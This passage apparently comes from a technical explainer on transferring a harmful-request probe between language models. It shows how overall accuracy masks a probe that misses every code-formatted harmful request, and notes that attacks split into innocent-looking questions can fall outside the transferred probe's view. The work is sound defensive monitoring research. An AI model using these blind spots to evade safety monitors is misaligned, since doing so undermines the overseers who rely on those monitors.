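It should then measure accuracy separately for each kind of request, because an overall score can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose the test set has 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, of which 960 are in plain English and 40 are written as code. The transferred probe catches 95% of the harmful English requests and none of the code, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. It classifies 912 + 8,910 = 9,822 of the 10,000 requests correctly, an accuracy of 98.2%. If it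 also caught 95% of the code, its accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point, to 98.6%.

Reconstruction measures are even less sensitive to the loss of a rare feature. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and on those tokens it accounts for half of the activation's squared distance from the mean. If that squared distance is average for the model, losing the feature entirely would raise the unexplained variance by about 0.005 percentage points.

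Some failures can't be fixed by adjusting the old probe at all. The larger model might recognise an attack that someone has split into several innocent-looking questions, while the smaller model never could. Its probe then has no direction for such attacks, and the larger model's direction for them may lie in the part of the space that the map down ignores. The company can test for this in two ways:

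- Train a new probe on the larger model's full activations. If it catches attacks that the transferred probe misses, the larger model has information that the translation or the old probe leaves out.
- Compute b − up(down(b)), the part of each activation that a round trip through the smaller model fails to restore, and look for features there that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This adapts Wu and Che's second dictionary to a pair of models.

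If the company also wants to use the probe's direction for steering, it has to shift the larger model's activations along that direction and check whether its answers change as expected on both harmful and harmless requests.

All these checks need labelled requests. If the company still has the ones it used for the old probe, it can run them through the larger model and quickly train a new linear probe, so transferring the old one saves little. Transfer is more useful when the original data are gone or can't be shared, or when the old result took a lot of work to produce, as with a large SAE and its labels. However, checking every feature also takes the most work in those cases.
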